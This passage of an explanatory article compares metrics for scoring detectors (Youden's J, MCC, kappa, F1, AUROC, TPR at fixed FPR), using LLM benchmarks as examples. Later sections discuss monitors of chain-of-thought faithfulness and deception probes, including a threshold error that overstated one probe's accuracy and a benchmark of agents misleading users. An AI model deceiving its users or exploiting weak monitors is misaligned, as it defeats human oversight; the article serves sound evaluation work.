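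Mistral Large's J of 0.01 reflects a small amount of skill. The published rates imply that about 5,020 of the scored samples are vulnerable and 4,670 are safe. Mistral Large left about 47 safe samples and at most two vulnerable ones unflagged, a split that random flagging would almost never produce. But a security team would still have to check 99% of the safe code, so this skill is of no practical use.

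AWS considers a model fit for production only if its FPR and FNR are both below 10%. That requires a J above 0.80, and the best result was 0.58. These scores don't measure how the models would do on ordinary code, because AWS deliberately kept samples that models found hard. The comparison may also be unfair to any model AWS used to filter the samples, because filtering would have removed some that the model could get right.

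AWS also tested each model with a single prompt and no tools, so the results don't measure complete security products, which often check a finding in several steps. AWS doubts that extra steps would help much with safe code, because a working exploit can confirm that code is vulnerable but no similar test can confirm that it's safe. That argument is reasonable, but AWS didn't test it.

### What the proof-of-exploit prompt changed

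The proof-of-exploit prompt made all 12 models flag less code, and J rose for every one. Discarding flags at random would have lowered J, because keeping a random share s of a detector's flags multiplies TPR, FPR and J by s. The flags the models dropped were therefore disproportionately on safe code. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's FPR fell from 0.957 to 0.325. Discarding flags at random to reach the same FPR would have left it with a TPR of 0.34 and a J of 0.01, but its actual J was 0.51.

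It's tempting to conclude that the prompt made the models better at understanding code. In the know-or-guess model, it did: Claude Opus 4.8 went from knowing the answer for 4% of the samples to knowing it for 51%. The degrees-of-suspicion model gives a different picture:

| Model | Share flagged, direct → proof | J, direct → proof | Separation, direct → proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% → 59% | 0.04 → 0.51 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
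| GPT-5.4 | 90% → 39% | 0.18 → 0.56 | 1.3 → 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% → 57% | 0.23 → 0.49 | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% → 55% | 0.53 → 0.58 | 1.8 → 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% → 68% | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.9 → 0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 5's J more than doubled, but its separation stayed the same, as we'd expect if the prompt had only raised the threshold for flagging. GPT-5.4 seems to have become both more cautious about flagging and better at telling the two kinds of code apart. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may have become slightly worse at telling them apart, in which case J rose only because the prompt raised thresholds that had been too low. The small improvement in Claude Opus 4.8's separation is less certain, since its direct-prompt figure depends on only about ten missed vulnerabilities.

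These separations assume equal bell curves, which two prompts aren't enough to check. The prompt may also have made some models reason more carefully, which could be a real improvement. To find out, an evaluator could run several prompts that range from lenient to strict and see whether the points lie on one curve. But someone who only has to choose between these two prompts, and cares equally about the two error rates, can use J without knowing this.

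### Obfuscated Android apps

Developers obfuscate an app when they rewrite its code to make it harder for others to understand, for example by replacing meaningful names with random letters. In *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps*, Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognize obfuscated apps. They made obfuscated versions of ten clean apps. The article gives the total number of obfuscated versions as 100 in one place and 110 in another. With 110, a detector that flags every app would have an accuracy and a precision of about 92%, so the researchers used J instead.

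Each model judged a random sample of an app's classes, which are units of code. The app counted as flagged if the share of flagged classes exceeded a threshold. Ferrari and colleagues tried six models, three prompts and nine thresholds.

DeepSeek-R1 had very high recall at most thresholds, but it flagged nearly all the clean apps too, so its J was about 0. With the most detailed prompt and a threshold of 0.1, GPT-5 mini flagged every obfuscated app and no clean ones, for a J of 1.00, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.77. Two conventional analysis tools, APKHunt and SEBASTiAn, also had a J of 0 because they flagged no apps. Another tool, Trueseeing, scored −0.77 because it flagged 4% of the obfuscated apps and 82% of the clean ones.

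The evidence against DeepSeek-R1 at low thresholds is convincing, but GPT-5 mini's perfect score is less convincing. With ten clean apps, one extra false alarm lowers J by 0.1. That perfect score is also the best of 162 combinations of model, prompt and threshold, selected on the same apps used to compute it. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced GPT-5 mini's J to 0.73. The number of clean apps is also uncertain, because Trueseeing's FPR of 82% is impossible with ten apps but would fit nine false alarms on 11 apps.

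Ferrari and colleagues then ran GPT-5 mini on 1,000 apps from Google Play and inspected 88 of them by hand, 44 that the model had flagged as obfuscated and 44 that it had not. They report a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96. These figures imply that about 36 of the flagged apps and one or two of the unflagged ones were obfuscated, so J was about 0.8 in this sample.

That figure is too high for the full set of apps. At a threshold of 0.1, the model flagged 72% of the 1,000 apps but only half of the sample. Weighting the sample to match raises FPR from about 0.16 to 0.33 and lowers J to about 0.65. J doesn't depend on the base rate when an evaluator selects items by their true labels, but selecting them by the detector's verdicts changes both TPR and FPR, so the evaluator has to weight the results before calculating J.

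### Report both error rates with J

Very different detectors can have the same J. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and another with these numbers swapped. Both have a J of 0.6. Something similar happened in the AWS results. Here is what two of the configurations would do with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 safe samples:

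| Configuration | Vulnerabilities missed | False alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 52 | 415 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, proof-of-exploit prompt | 336 | 101 | 0.56 |

GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher J, but it misses more than six times as many vulnerabilities. A team checking software that controls medical equipment might prefer Claude Opus 5 despite the false alarms, while a team with two reviewers for thousands of low-risk programs might prefer GPT-5.4. J weights a percentage point of TPR and a percentage point of FPR equally, which may not always match what decision-makers want (*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*). Every table that reports J should therefore include TPR and FPR.

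When positives are rare, readers also need to know how many flags will be wrong. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that J tends towards TPR when the event is rare and correct forecasts of "no" dominate the table. Finley's forecasts had a J of 0.52, a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of only 2.6%. But there were so many days and districts without tornadoes that 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

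## Choosing between J, MCC, kappa, F1 and the product of the two rates

Researchers who score yes-or-no verdicts also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), Cohen's kappa, F1 and, more recently, the product of TPR and TNR. These metrics can rank the same detectors in different orders. We can see why by writing each metric in terms of J, the base rate p and the share q of items that the detector flags.

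### MCC and kappa are J times a factor

MCC is the ordinary correlation between truth and verdicts when both are coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. In terms of the four counts,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

If we write each count as a share of all items, then TP = p × TPR, FN = p(1 − TPR), FP = (1 − p) × FPR and TN = (1 − p)(1 − FPR). The top of the fraction simplifies to p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR), or p(1 − p)J. The four sums under the root are q, p, 1 − p and 1 − q. Therefore

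MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Cohen's kappa is the corrected accuracy from the first section, where the chance baseline is a guesser that flags as many items as the detector does. That guesser has an expected accuracy of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The detector's share of true positives is higher than the guesser's by p × TPR − pq. Since q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, this difference equals p(1 − p)J, and the difference in true negatives is the same. A perfect detector's accuracy is higher than the guesser's by p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so

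kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

MCC and kappa each equal J times a positive number, so they have the same sign as J and are zero exactly when J is zero. (If a detector flags everything or nothing, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, and evaluators usually set the result to 0.) When a detector flags as many items as there are positives, q equals p, and J, MCC and kappa are equal. Otherwise they differ, and kappa is never further from zero than MCC.

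The multipliers contain p, so MCC and kappa change with the base rate even if the detector doesn't. Here is a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 on two test sets:

| Metric | 50% of items positive | 1% of items positive |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| F1 for flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.02 |

On the second test set, the detector flags 10.7% of the items although only 1% are positive. Most of its flags are false alarms, which lowers MCC, kappa and F1.

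*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a review of fall detection devices, calls MCC robust to imbalanced datasets. It is robust in that always giving the majority verdict scores zero, but MCCs from test sets with different base rates still aren't comparable.

### The product of TPR and TNR

The product of TPR and TNR, which is the square of their geometric mean (the g-mean), is only partly chance-corrected. It is 0 for a detector that flags everything, because TNR is 0, and for one that flags nothing, because TPR is 0. But a guesser that flags each item with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a fair coin.

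A detector with real skill can have a lower product of the two rates than a fair coin, which scores 0.25. TPR and TNR add up to 1 + J, so for a given J the product is largest when the two rates are equal and smallest when one of them is 1. With a J of 0.2, the product is 0.36 if both rates are 0.6 but only 0.20 if TPR is 0.2 and TNR is 1.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a modified product to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer to a medical question. Another language model, the monitor, then reads only the reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. The monitor is the detector, and the positives are the answers that the cue caused.

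A single response doesn't show whether the model would have given the cued answer anyway. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sample answers to each question with and without the cue and estimate the share of cued answers that the cue caused:

R = (rate of cued answers with the cue − rate without it) / rate with the cue

If a model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, R is 2/3. The monitor should then flag at least two thirds of the cued answers, so the adjusted TPR is the share it flags divided by R, capped at 1.

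They also measure two separate TNRs, one on responses to questions without the cue and one on responses in which the model saw the cue but gave a different answer. The score is

g-mean² = adjusted TPR × √(TNR without the cue × TNR with the cue)

Separate TNRs stop a monitor from scoring well merely by avoiding false alarms when there is no cue. Suppose R is 2/3 and a monitor flags half of the cued answers, for an adjusted TPR of 0.75. If its TNR is 98% on responses without a cue but only 50% on responses where the model resisted the cue, it scores 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.53. With a TNR of 98% on both groups, it would score 0.735.

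A monitor that always or never flags still scores 0, but the adjustment to TPR raises the scores of random guessers. A guesser with flag rate q gets an adjusted TPR of q/R, capped at 1, and two TNRs of 1 − q. When R is 2/3, flagging half the responses at random scores 0.375. If the cue caused only a quarter of the cued answers, flagging a quarter of the responses at random would score 0.75.

The chance level therefore depends on R, which varies between questions and models. In the medical test, one model trained to keep its reasoning very short scored 0.49. This is probably better than chance, because the cues point to wrong answers that the model may rarely choose without them. If so, R would be close to 1, and the best possible guesser would score only a little above 0.25. Publishing a random monitor's score next to each result would show whether the result is better than chance.

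### Six citation checkers under five metrics

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations. It contains accurate bibliography entries for real papers and invented entries, which either describe papers that don't exist or give the wrong authors, title or venue for real ones. The development split has 1,119 entries, of which 606 (54.2%) are invented, so a tool that flags every entry gets an F1 of 0.703.

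The table compares five language models working from memory with DOI-only, a simple program that checks whether an entry's digital identifier leads to a real record. The MCC and F1 values are the published ones, and the other metrics are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | J | MCC | Kappa | TPR × TNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 0.54 | 0.538 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.783 |
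| Mistral Large | 0.716 | 0.250 | 0.47 | 0.465 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.43 | 0.473 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.43 | 0.442 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.21 | 0.268 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.727 |
| DOI-only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.253 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.347 |
| Flag everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.703 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.520 |

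DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less than half its J. It wrongly flags 70% of the real citations, compared with 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These false positives lower its F1 only mildly, because more than half of the entries are invented and most flags would be correct even if a detector flagged nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 is lower than the F1 for flagging every entry. Kim and colleagues also tested small open-weight models that flagged more than 95% of the entries. Flagging 95% at random would give an F1 of about 0.69.

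F1 also depends on which class we call positive. If we called real citations positive instead of invented ones, the same verdicts would give Gemini 2.5 Pro an F1 of 0.74 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.42, reversing their order. The other four metrics wouldn't change.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same J, 0.426. GPT-5.1 catches 36 percentage points more of the invented citations and wrongly flags 36 points more of the real ones. The other metrics break the tie in different ways:

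- Gemini 2.5 Pro has the higher MCC. For a given J, MCC grows as the share of flagged items moves away from one half in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags 28% of the entries and GPT-5.1 flags 64%, which is closer to half.
- GPT-5.1 has the higher kappa. For a given J, kappa is higher for the detector that gives the majority verdict more often, and here most entries are invented. If fewer than half had been invented, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had the higher kappa.
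- GPT-5.1 has the higher product, because its TPR and TNR (0.837 and 0.589) are closer together than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.476 and 0.950).
- GPT-5.1 has the higher F1, mostly because it flags more than twice as many entries.

The choice between the two models depends on how bad a missed invention is compared with a false accusation. None of these tie-breakers measures that, so none is a good reason to prefer one model to the other.

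The same effect of flag rates gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a slightly higher MCC than Mistral Large, although Mistral Large has the higher J. Another example is a version of GPT-5.1 that can look up each citation in databases up to five times. It has a TPR of 0.967 and an FPR of 0.478, so it flags about three quarters of the entries. Its J is lower than that of GPT-5.4 without lookups (0.49 against 0.54), but its MCC (0.558 against 0.538) and F1 (0.816 against 0.783) are higher.

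DOI-only's product of 0.21 is lower than the coin's, even though DOI-only flags invented citations five times as often as real ones. A reader who saw only the product would conclude that flipping a coin is better.

Small gaps in this table mean little, because the online services behind the models change over time. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May and again in September, and its FPR rose from 0.072 to 0.154. A difference of 0.008 in MCC, like the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large, could easily disappear in a new run.

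### An abstention rule can move a detector up or down the table

Kim and colleagues also tested bibtex-updater, their own program for checking citations against databases. It reached no decision on 154 of the 1,119 entries, and roughly two thirds of those were invented. They published its scores under three rules:

| Rule for undecided entries | TPR | FPR | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.992 | 0.056 | 0.94 | 0.971 |
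| Count them as not flagged | 0.820 | 0.051 | 0.77 | 0.880 |
| Count them as flagged | 0.987 | 0.140 | 0.85 | 0.937 |

The main results table in *HALLMARK* uses the middle rule for bibtex-updater but drops undecided entries for the language models. Scored this way, bibtex-updater's J of 0.77 is just above the 0.76 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the language models without lookups, but its F1 of 0.880 is below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.893. Dropping undecided entries for bibtex-updater too would make it look nearly perfect and put it far ahead on both metrics, because almost all of its misses under the middle rule are entries it didn't decide. Counting undecided entries as flagged for both systems would also put it ahead, with a J of 0.85 against 0.74.

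The mixture puts Kim and colleagues' own tool, bibtex-updater, at a disadvantage. They leave it out of the ranking because they developed it alongside the benchmark and it may do worse on other kinds of invented citation. But the example shows that the abstention rule can matter more than the choice between J and MCC, and that a table should apply one rule to every row.

Technical failures can have the same effect. On HALLMARK's test split, connection errors left DeepSeek-R1 without a verdict on 180 of 831 entries. Its TPR is 0.809 if we drop those entries and 0.644 if we count them as not flagged.

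### Which properties a metric can have at once

Powers (2020, first published in 2011) warns in *Evaluation* that a less skilled system can look better on recall, precision, F1 or accuracy. He measures skill by informedness, which is another name for J when the verdicts are yes or no. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are an example of the problem he describes.

Powers also introduced a counterpart called markedness, which reverses the roles of truth and verdict and measures how much more often flagged items are positive than unflagged ones. Its formula is precision + NPV − 1, where NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of unflagged items that are truly negative. In our notation,

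markedness = J × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

MCC² is the product of J (also called informedness) and markedness, so when both are positive, MCC is their geometric mean. Unlike J, MCC depends on the base rate, because markedness measures how trustworthy the flags are, which changes with the proportion of positives in the test set.

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, listed properties that a metric should have and proved which metrics have them. They call one property, a *constant baseline*, perhaps the most important. A metric has a constant baseline if flagging a fixed number of items at random gives the same expected score whatever that number is. Their definition excludes flagging everything and flagging nothing. Including those two strategies gives the definition of a chance-corrected metric from the first section.

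Balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC have a constant baseline, and accuracy and F1 don't. Since J is a rescaled version of balanced accuracy, it has one too. Three other properties separate these metrics further:

- **Symmetry between truth and verdicts.** The score should stay the same if we treat the verdicts as the truth and the truth as the verdicts. MCC, kappa, F1 and accuracy pass, but balanced accuracy fails, and so does J. This isn't the same as renaming the two classes, which leaves J unchanged.
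- **Strong monotonicity.** The score should rise whenever we add a correct verdict or remove a wrong one. MCC, accuracy and balanced accuracy pass for yes-or-no verdicts. F1 fails because it ignores correctly unflagged negatives. Kappa also fails, but only for detectors that do worse than chance.
- **Distance.** It should be possible to turn the score into a distance between two sets of verdicts, so that two sets that are both close to a third can't be too far from each other. Of these metrics, only accuracy passes.

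Gösgens and colleagues proved that no metric can have both the distance property and a constant baseline. MCC lacks the distance property, as an example with four items shows. Suppose detector A flags only item 1, B flags items 1 and 2, and C flags only item 2. The MCC is 0.58 between A and B, 0.58 between B and C, and −0.33 between A and C. If we define distance as 1 − MCC, A and C are 1.33 apart, but the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.85, which violates the triangle inequality. With accuracy, the inequality holds in this example, because A and B disagree on one item, B and C on one, and A and C on two.

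The distance property matters when the reference labels only approximate the truth, because it limits how much label errors can distort the score. In most detection evaluations, a constant baseline matters more, since an evaluator can check the labels but can't stop a detector from flagging too much. Anyone who needs something close to both properties can use the angle whose cosine is MCC, which is a true distance and has an approximately constant baseline.

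J's lack of symmetry between truth and verdicts isn't a serious fault either. Symmetry makes sense when comparing two human raters with equal authority. In a detection evaluation, the evaluator sets the true labels and the detector supplies the verdicts, so there's no reason to expect the same score if the two are swapped. Gösgens and colleagues themselves accept that some applications justify an asymmetric metric.

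These results rule out some metrics but don't identify a single best one. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) classes a constant baseline as a "structural" property, meaning one that can help people interpret a metric but doesn't express what a particular application needs. That distinction is useful, but for benchmarks a constant baseline is also something the application needs, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a detector has any skill needs a score that a guesser can't raise.

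### The case for MCC over J

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC as a standard metric, arguing that it is high only if a detector does well in all four cells of the table of counts. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also recommend it over balanced accuracy, informedness and markedness.

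The formulas support the argument about the four cells, because MCC² is J times markedness and neither factor can exceed 1. An MCC of 0.9 therefore requires both to be at least 0.81, which means that TPR, TNR, precision and NPV must all be at least 0.81. A J of 0.9 guarantees that TPR and TNR are at least 0.9, but it does not guarantee any level of precision. In the example with 1% positives, a detector with a J of 0.70 had an MCC of 0.23 because most of its flags were wrong.

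The main objection is that the warning is reliable only if the test set's base rate matches the one in use. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) require a metric for choosing judges to be independent of prevalence, and they reject correlation-based metrics, which include MCC. Evaluators usually decide how many positives to include, and often choose about half to estimate both error rates precisely. The MCC then reflects how reliable the flags are in a mix of positives and negatives that may never occur in use.

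HALLMARK shows that this can change a ranking. Kim and colleagues report that MCC moves by at most 0.03 between their two main splits, but the splits have similar base rates, 54.2% and 62.5%. They consider 2% a realistic share of invented citations at a conference. If TPR and FPR stayed the same at that base rate, two of the models would change places:

| Detector | J | MCC at 54.2% invented | MCC at 2% invented |
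|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that GPT-5.4's false alarms would outnumber its hits at a real conference, which Chicco and colleagues could fairly cite as evidence that J isn't enough. But an MCC calculated from the benchmark has the same problem, since it also ranks GPT-5.4 first. Publishing TPR and FPR solves this, because anyone can then calculate MCC or precision at the base rate they expect. MCC is a reasonable choice when the test set is a random sample of the cases the detector will be used on, and J is better when the evaluator chose the proportion of positives.

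Chicco and Jurman (2023) go further in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. But MCC describes verdicts at one threshold, while AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items. A low MCC therefore doesn't show whether a detector ranks items badly or ranks them well but has a badly placed threshold, as TruthScan, the deepfake detector in the first section, did.

### Does chance matter when the truth is known?

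Collot and colleagues also write that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known," which seems to undermine the case for chance-corrected metrics. They argue that kappa and similar metrics measure how consistently two raters label the same items, whereas someone choosing a judge wants to know how accurate it is against the ground truth.

A detector can score well by guessing even when the evaluator knows the correct answers, so the number of correct verdicts doesn't show how many would have been right without any skill. Kim and colleagues know which citations in their benchmark they invented, and flagging every citation still gets an F1 of 0.703. Chance agreement raises a special problem for two human raters when neither is an authority, because their agreement is then the only evidence that either is right, and some of it will be luck.

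Collot and colleagues also favour metrics that correct for chance, namely balanced accuracy and J. They describe a J of 0 as the level of random guessing.

Their three stated criteria are independence from prevalence, symmetry between the two classes, and attention to performance on both. TPR × TNR also meets all three, so the criteria don't single out J. But a fair coin scores 0.25 on the product, which is higher than DOI-only, even though DOI-only has some skill. Ruling out the product requires either a criterion about chance or their separate argument about how a judge distorts measured differences between models.

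The claim is partly right, because kappa's correction for chance depends on the base rate. Collot and colleagues point out that this correction can push the score towards zero when one class is rare, even if the detector handles that class well. In the example above, kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.12 although the detector did not change. This is a reason to avoid kappa when comparing detectors across test sets, though it doesn't justify ignoring chance.

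### Comparing the metrics

Of the metrics in the table below, only J has all four properties, so it is a good default for comparing detectors on a test set whose base rate the evaluator chose. The table's answers about random flags refer to average scores.

| Metric | 0 for flagging everything or nothing? | 0 for random flags? | Independent of the base rate? | Unchanged if positives and negatives swap labels? |
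|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | No, 0.5 | No, 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| MCC | Yes, by convention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kappa | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TPR × TNR | Yes | No, up to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | Only for flagging nothing | No, up to 2p / (1 + p) | No | No |

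## Scoring detectors that output a number: detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, and AUROC

Many detectors return a number instead of a yes or no, such as the probability that a machine wrote a text or a rating of how likely an answer is to be a lie. An evaluator can set a threshold to turn these scores into flags and then calculate J as before, but J depends on the threshold as well as the detector. TruthScan, the deepfake detector from the first section, had a J of only 0.35 at a threshold of 0.5, although it ranked fakes above real images 92% of the time.

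AUROC combines all thresholds, the largest J uses the best one, and TPR at a fixed FPR uses the one that produces a chosen false positive rate.

### From scores to an ROC curve

Suppose a detector gives four positives the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five negatives the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold above 0.9 flags nothing. As we lower it, the detector flags one more item at a time, starting with the highest score. Each new positive raises TPR by 1/4, and each new negative raises FPR by 1/5:

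| Flag scores of at least | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

These points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve on the plot of TPR against FPR from the section on Youden's J. The largest J on this curve is 0.55, at a threshold of 0.6, and the TPR at an FPR of 20% is 0.75.

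AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, with a tie counting as half. Here the positive scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, so AUROC is 0.80. The shares of negatives that outscore each of the four positives are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and their average is 0.2, or 1 − AUROC. So 1 − AUROC is the FPR that an evaluator would have to accept to detect a positive, averaged over all positives.

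Scores that have nothing to do with the truth get a different value on each metric:

- AUROC is 0.5 on average.
- The largest J is 0 in the whole population, because TPR and FPR are equal at every threshold. On a test set, luck usually makes it higher. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, it averages about 0.08.
- TPR at a fixed FPR is the FPR itself, so it is 0.01 at an FPR of 1%.

Since J = TPR − FPR, the TPR at an FPR of 1% is J at that threshold plus 0.01. Ranking detectors by either number gives the same order. A detector that flags everything has an FPR of 100%, which exceeds the limit, and one that guesses at random within the limit catches at most 1% of the positives on average.

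### Two detectors with the same AUROC

A hypothetical detector, P, gives 60% of the positives the highest scores and scores everything else at random. A second hypothetical detector, N, gives 60% of the negatives the lowest scores and scores everything else at random.

P catches 60% of the positives without a false alarm. After that it is guessing, so its TPR is 0.6 + 0.4 × FPR. N can't tell the positives from the 40% of negatives that it doesn't recognize, so its TPR is FPR / 0.4 until the FPR reaches 40%, where it has caught every positive. Both have an AUROC of 0.80 and a largest J of 0.60, but they are useful for very different things:

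| FPR | TPR of P | TPR of N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.600 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.604 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.620 | 0.125 |
| 28.6% | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 40% | 0.760 | 1.000 |

The curves cross at an FPR of 28.6%. P is much better for accusing people, and N is better for clearing items that nobody needs to check.

Something similar happens with real detectors. In their tests of detectors of machine-written text, Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, included Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which both work from the probabilities that language models assign to the words:

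| Source of machine text | Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.947 | 0.519 |
| ChatGPT | Binoculars | 0.947 | 0.907 |
| Google PaLM | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.953 | 0.660 |
| Google PaLM | Binoculars | 0.945 | 0.914 |

On ChatGPT text, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT have equal AUROCs, but Binoculars has a far higher TPR at an FPR of 1%. On PaLM text, Fast-DetectGPT has the higher AUROC but the lower TPR at that FPR, so their ROC curves must cross.

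Like detector P, Binoculars detects most positives and ranks the rest roughly at random. Its published AUROC of 0.947 means that, on average, about 5% of human texts score higher than a ChatGPT text. For 91% of the ChatGPT texts, at most 1% of human texts score higher, so for the other 9% the share must average about half. The ChatGPT texts that Fast-DetectGPT misses at an FPR of 1% are much closer to the threshold, with about 10% of human texts scoring higher on average.

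### The case for low false positive rates

The practice of reporting TPR at a very low FPR spread from research on membership inference, a privacy attack in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Records from the training data are the positives. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) warned that published attacks looked good partly because researchers reported accuracy, precision and recall but not the FPR, which was high.

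Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed TPR at a low FPR as the remedy. They compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is useless.

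A real attack shows the opposite pattern. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data, so a simple attack flags the records with the smallest errors. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, with 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, for a J of 0.20. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which the attack ranks as most likely to be training images, only 48% were. None of the 1% with the largest errors were training images, so the attack, like detector N, is good at recognizing negatives. Its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and it was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

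Accuracy can rank attacks differently from TPR at a low FPR. One earlier attack had an accuracy of 59.5% but failed completely at low FPRs, while another had an accuracy of 53.5% and did better there. AUROC doesn't solve the problem, because more than half of the area comes from FPRs above 50%, which no attacker would accept. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, because FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot. They also suggest reporting TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Later work adopted this approach, and *LeakBoost* (2026) describes a focus on low FPRs as the convention in the field.

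Only part of this argument applies to detectors of deception or other misbehaviour by AI models. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, but a monitor that catches only one lie in a thousand isn't much protection, even if its alarms are reliable. The better reason for a low FPR here is that misbehaviour may be rare. If a model lies in one answer out of 1,000, a detector with an FPR of 5% will produce about 50 false alarms for every lie, even if it catches them all.

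### Deception probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect when a language model was being deceptive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites their reported result as a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%.

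When Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute replicated the probe, they found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), and a response's score is the average over its tokens. The code pooled the tokens from all the honest responses and chose a threshold that 1% of those tokens exceeded. It should have averaged the scores within each response first, then chosen a threshold that 1% of the honest responses exceeded. With this correction, TPR fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, since it catches fewer lies, so the original one flagged more than 1% of honest responses.

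A newer result has a similar complication. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as broken tools or conflicting instructions. A language model then judged whether the agents' reports misled the user. To test probes, the researchers replayed the records of runs by Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read GLM's activations. Each run's score was its highest token score.

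| Detector | Positives | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for false claims | 37 | 0.979 | 0.189 | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| Probes for any deception | 39 | 0.943 | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.744 |
| Random flags, 16 turns per run | – | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

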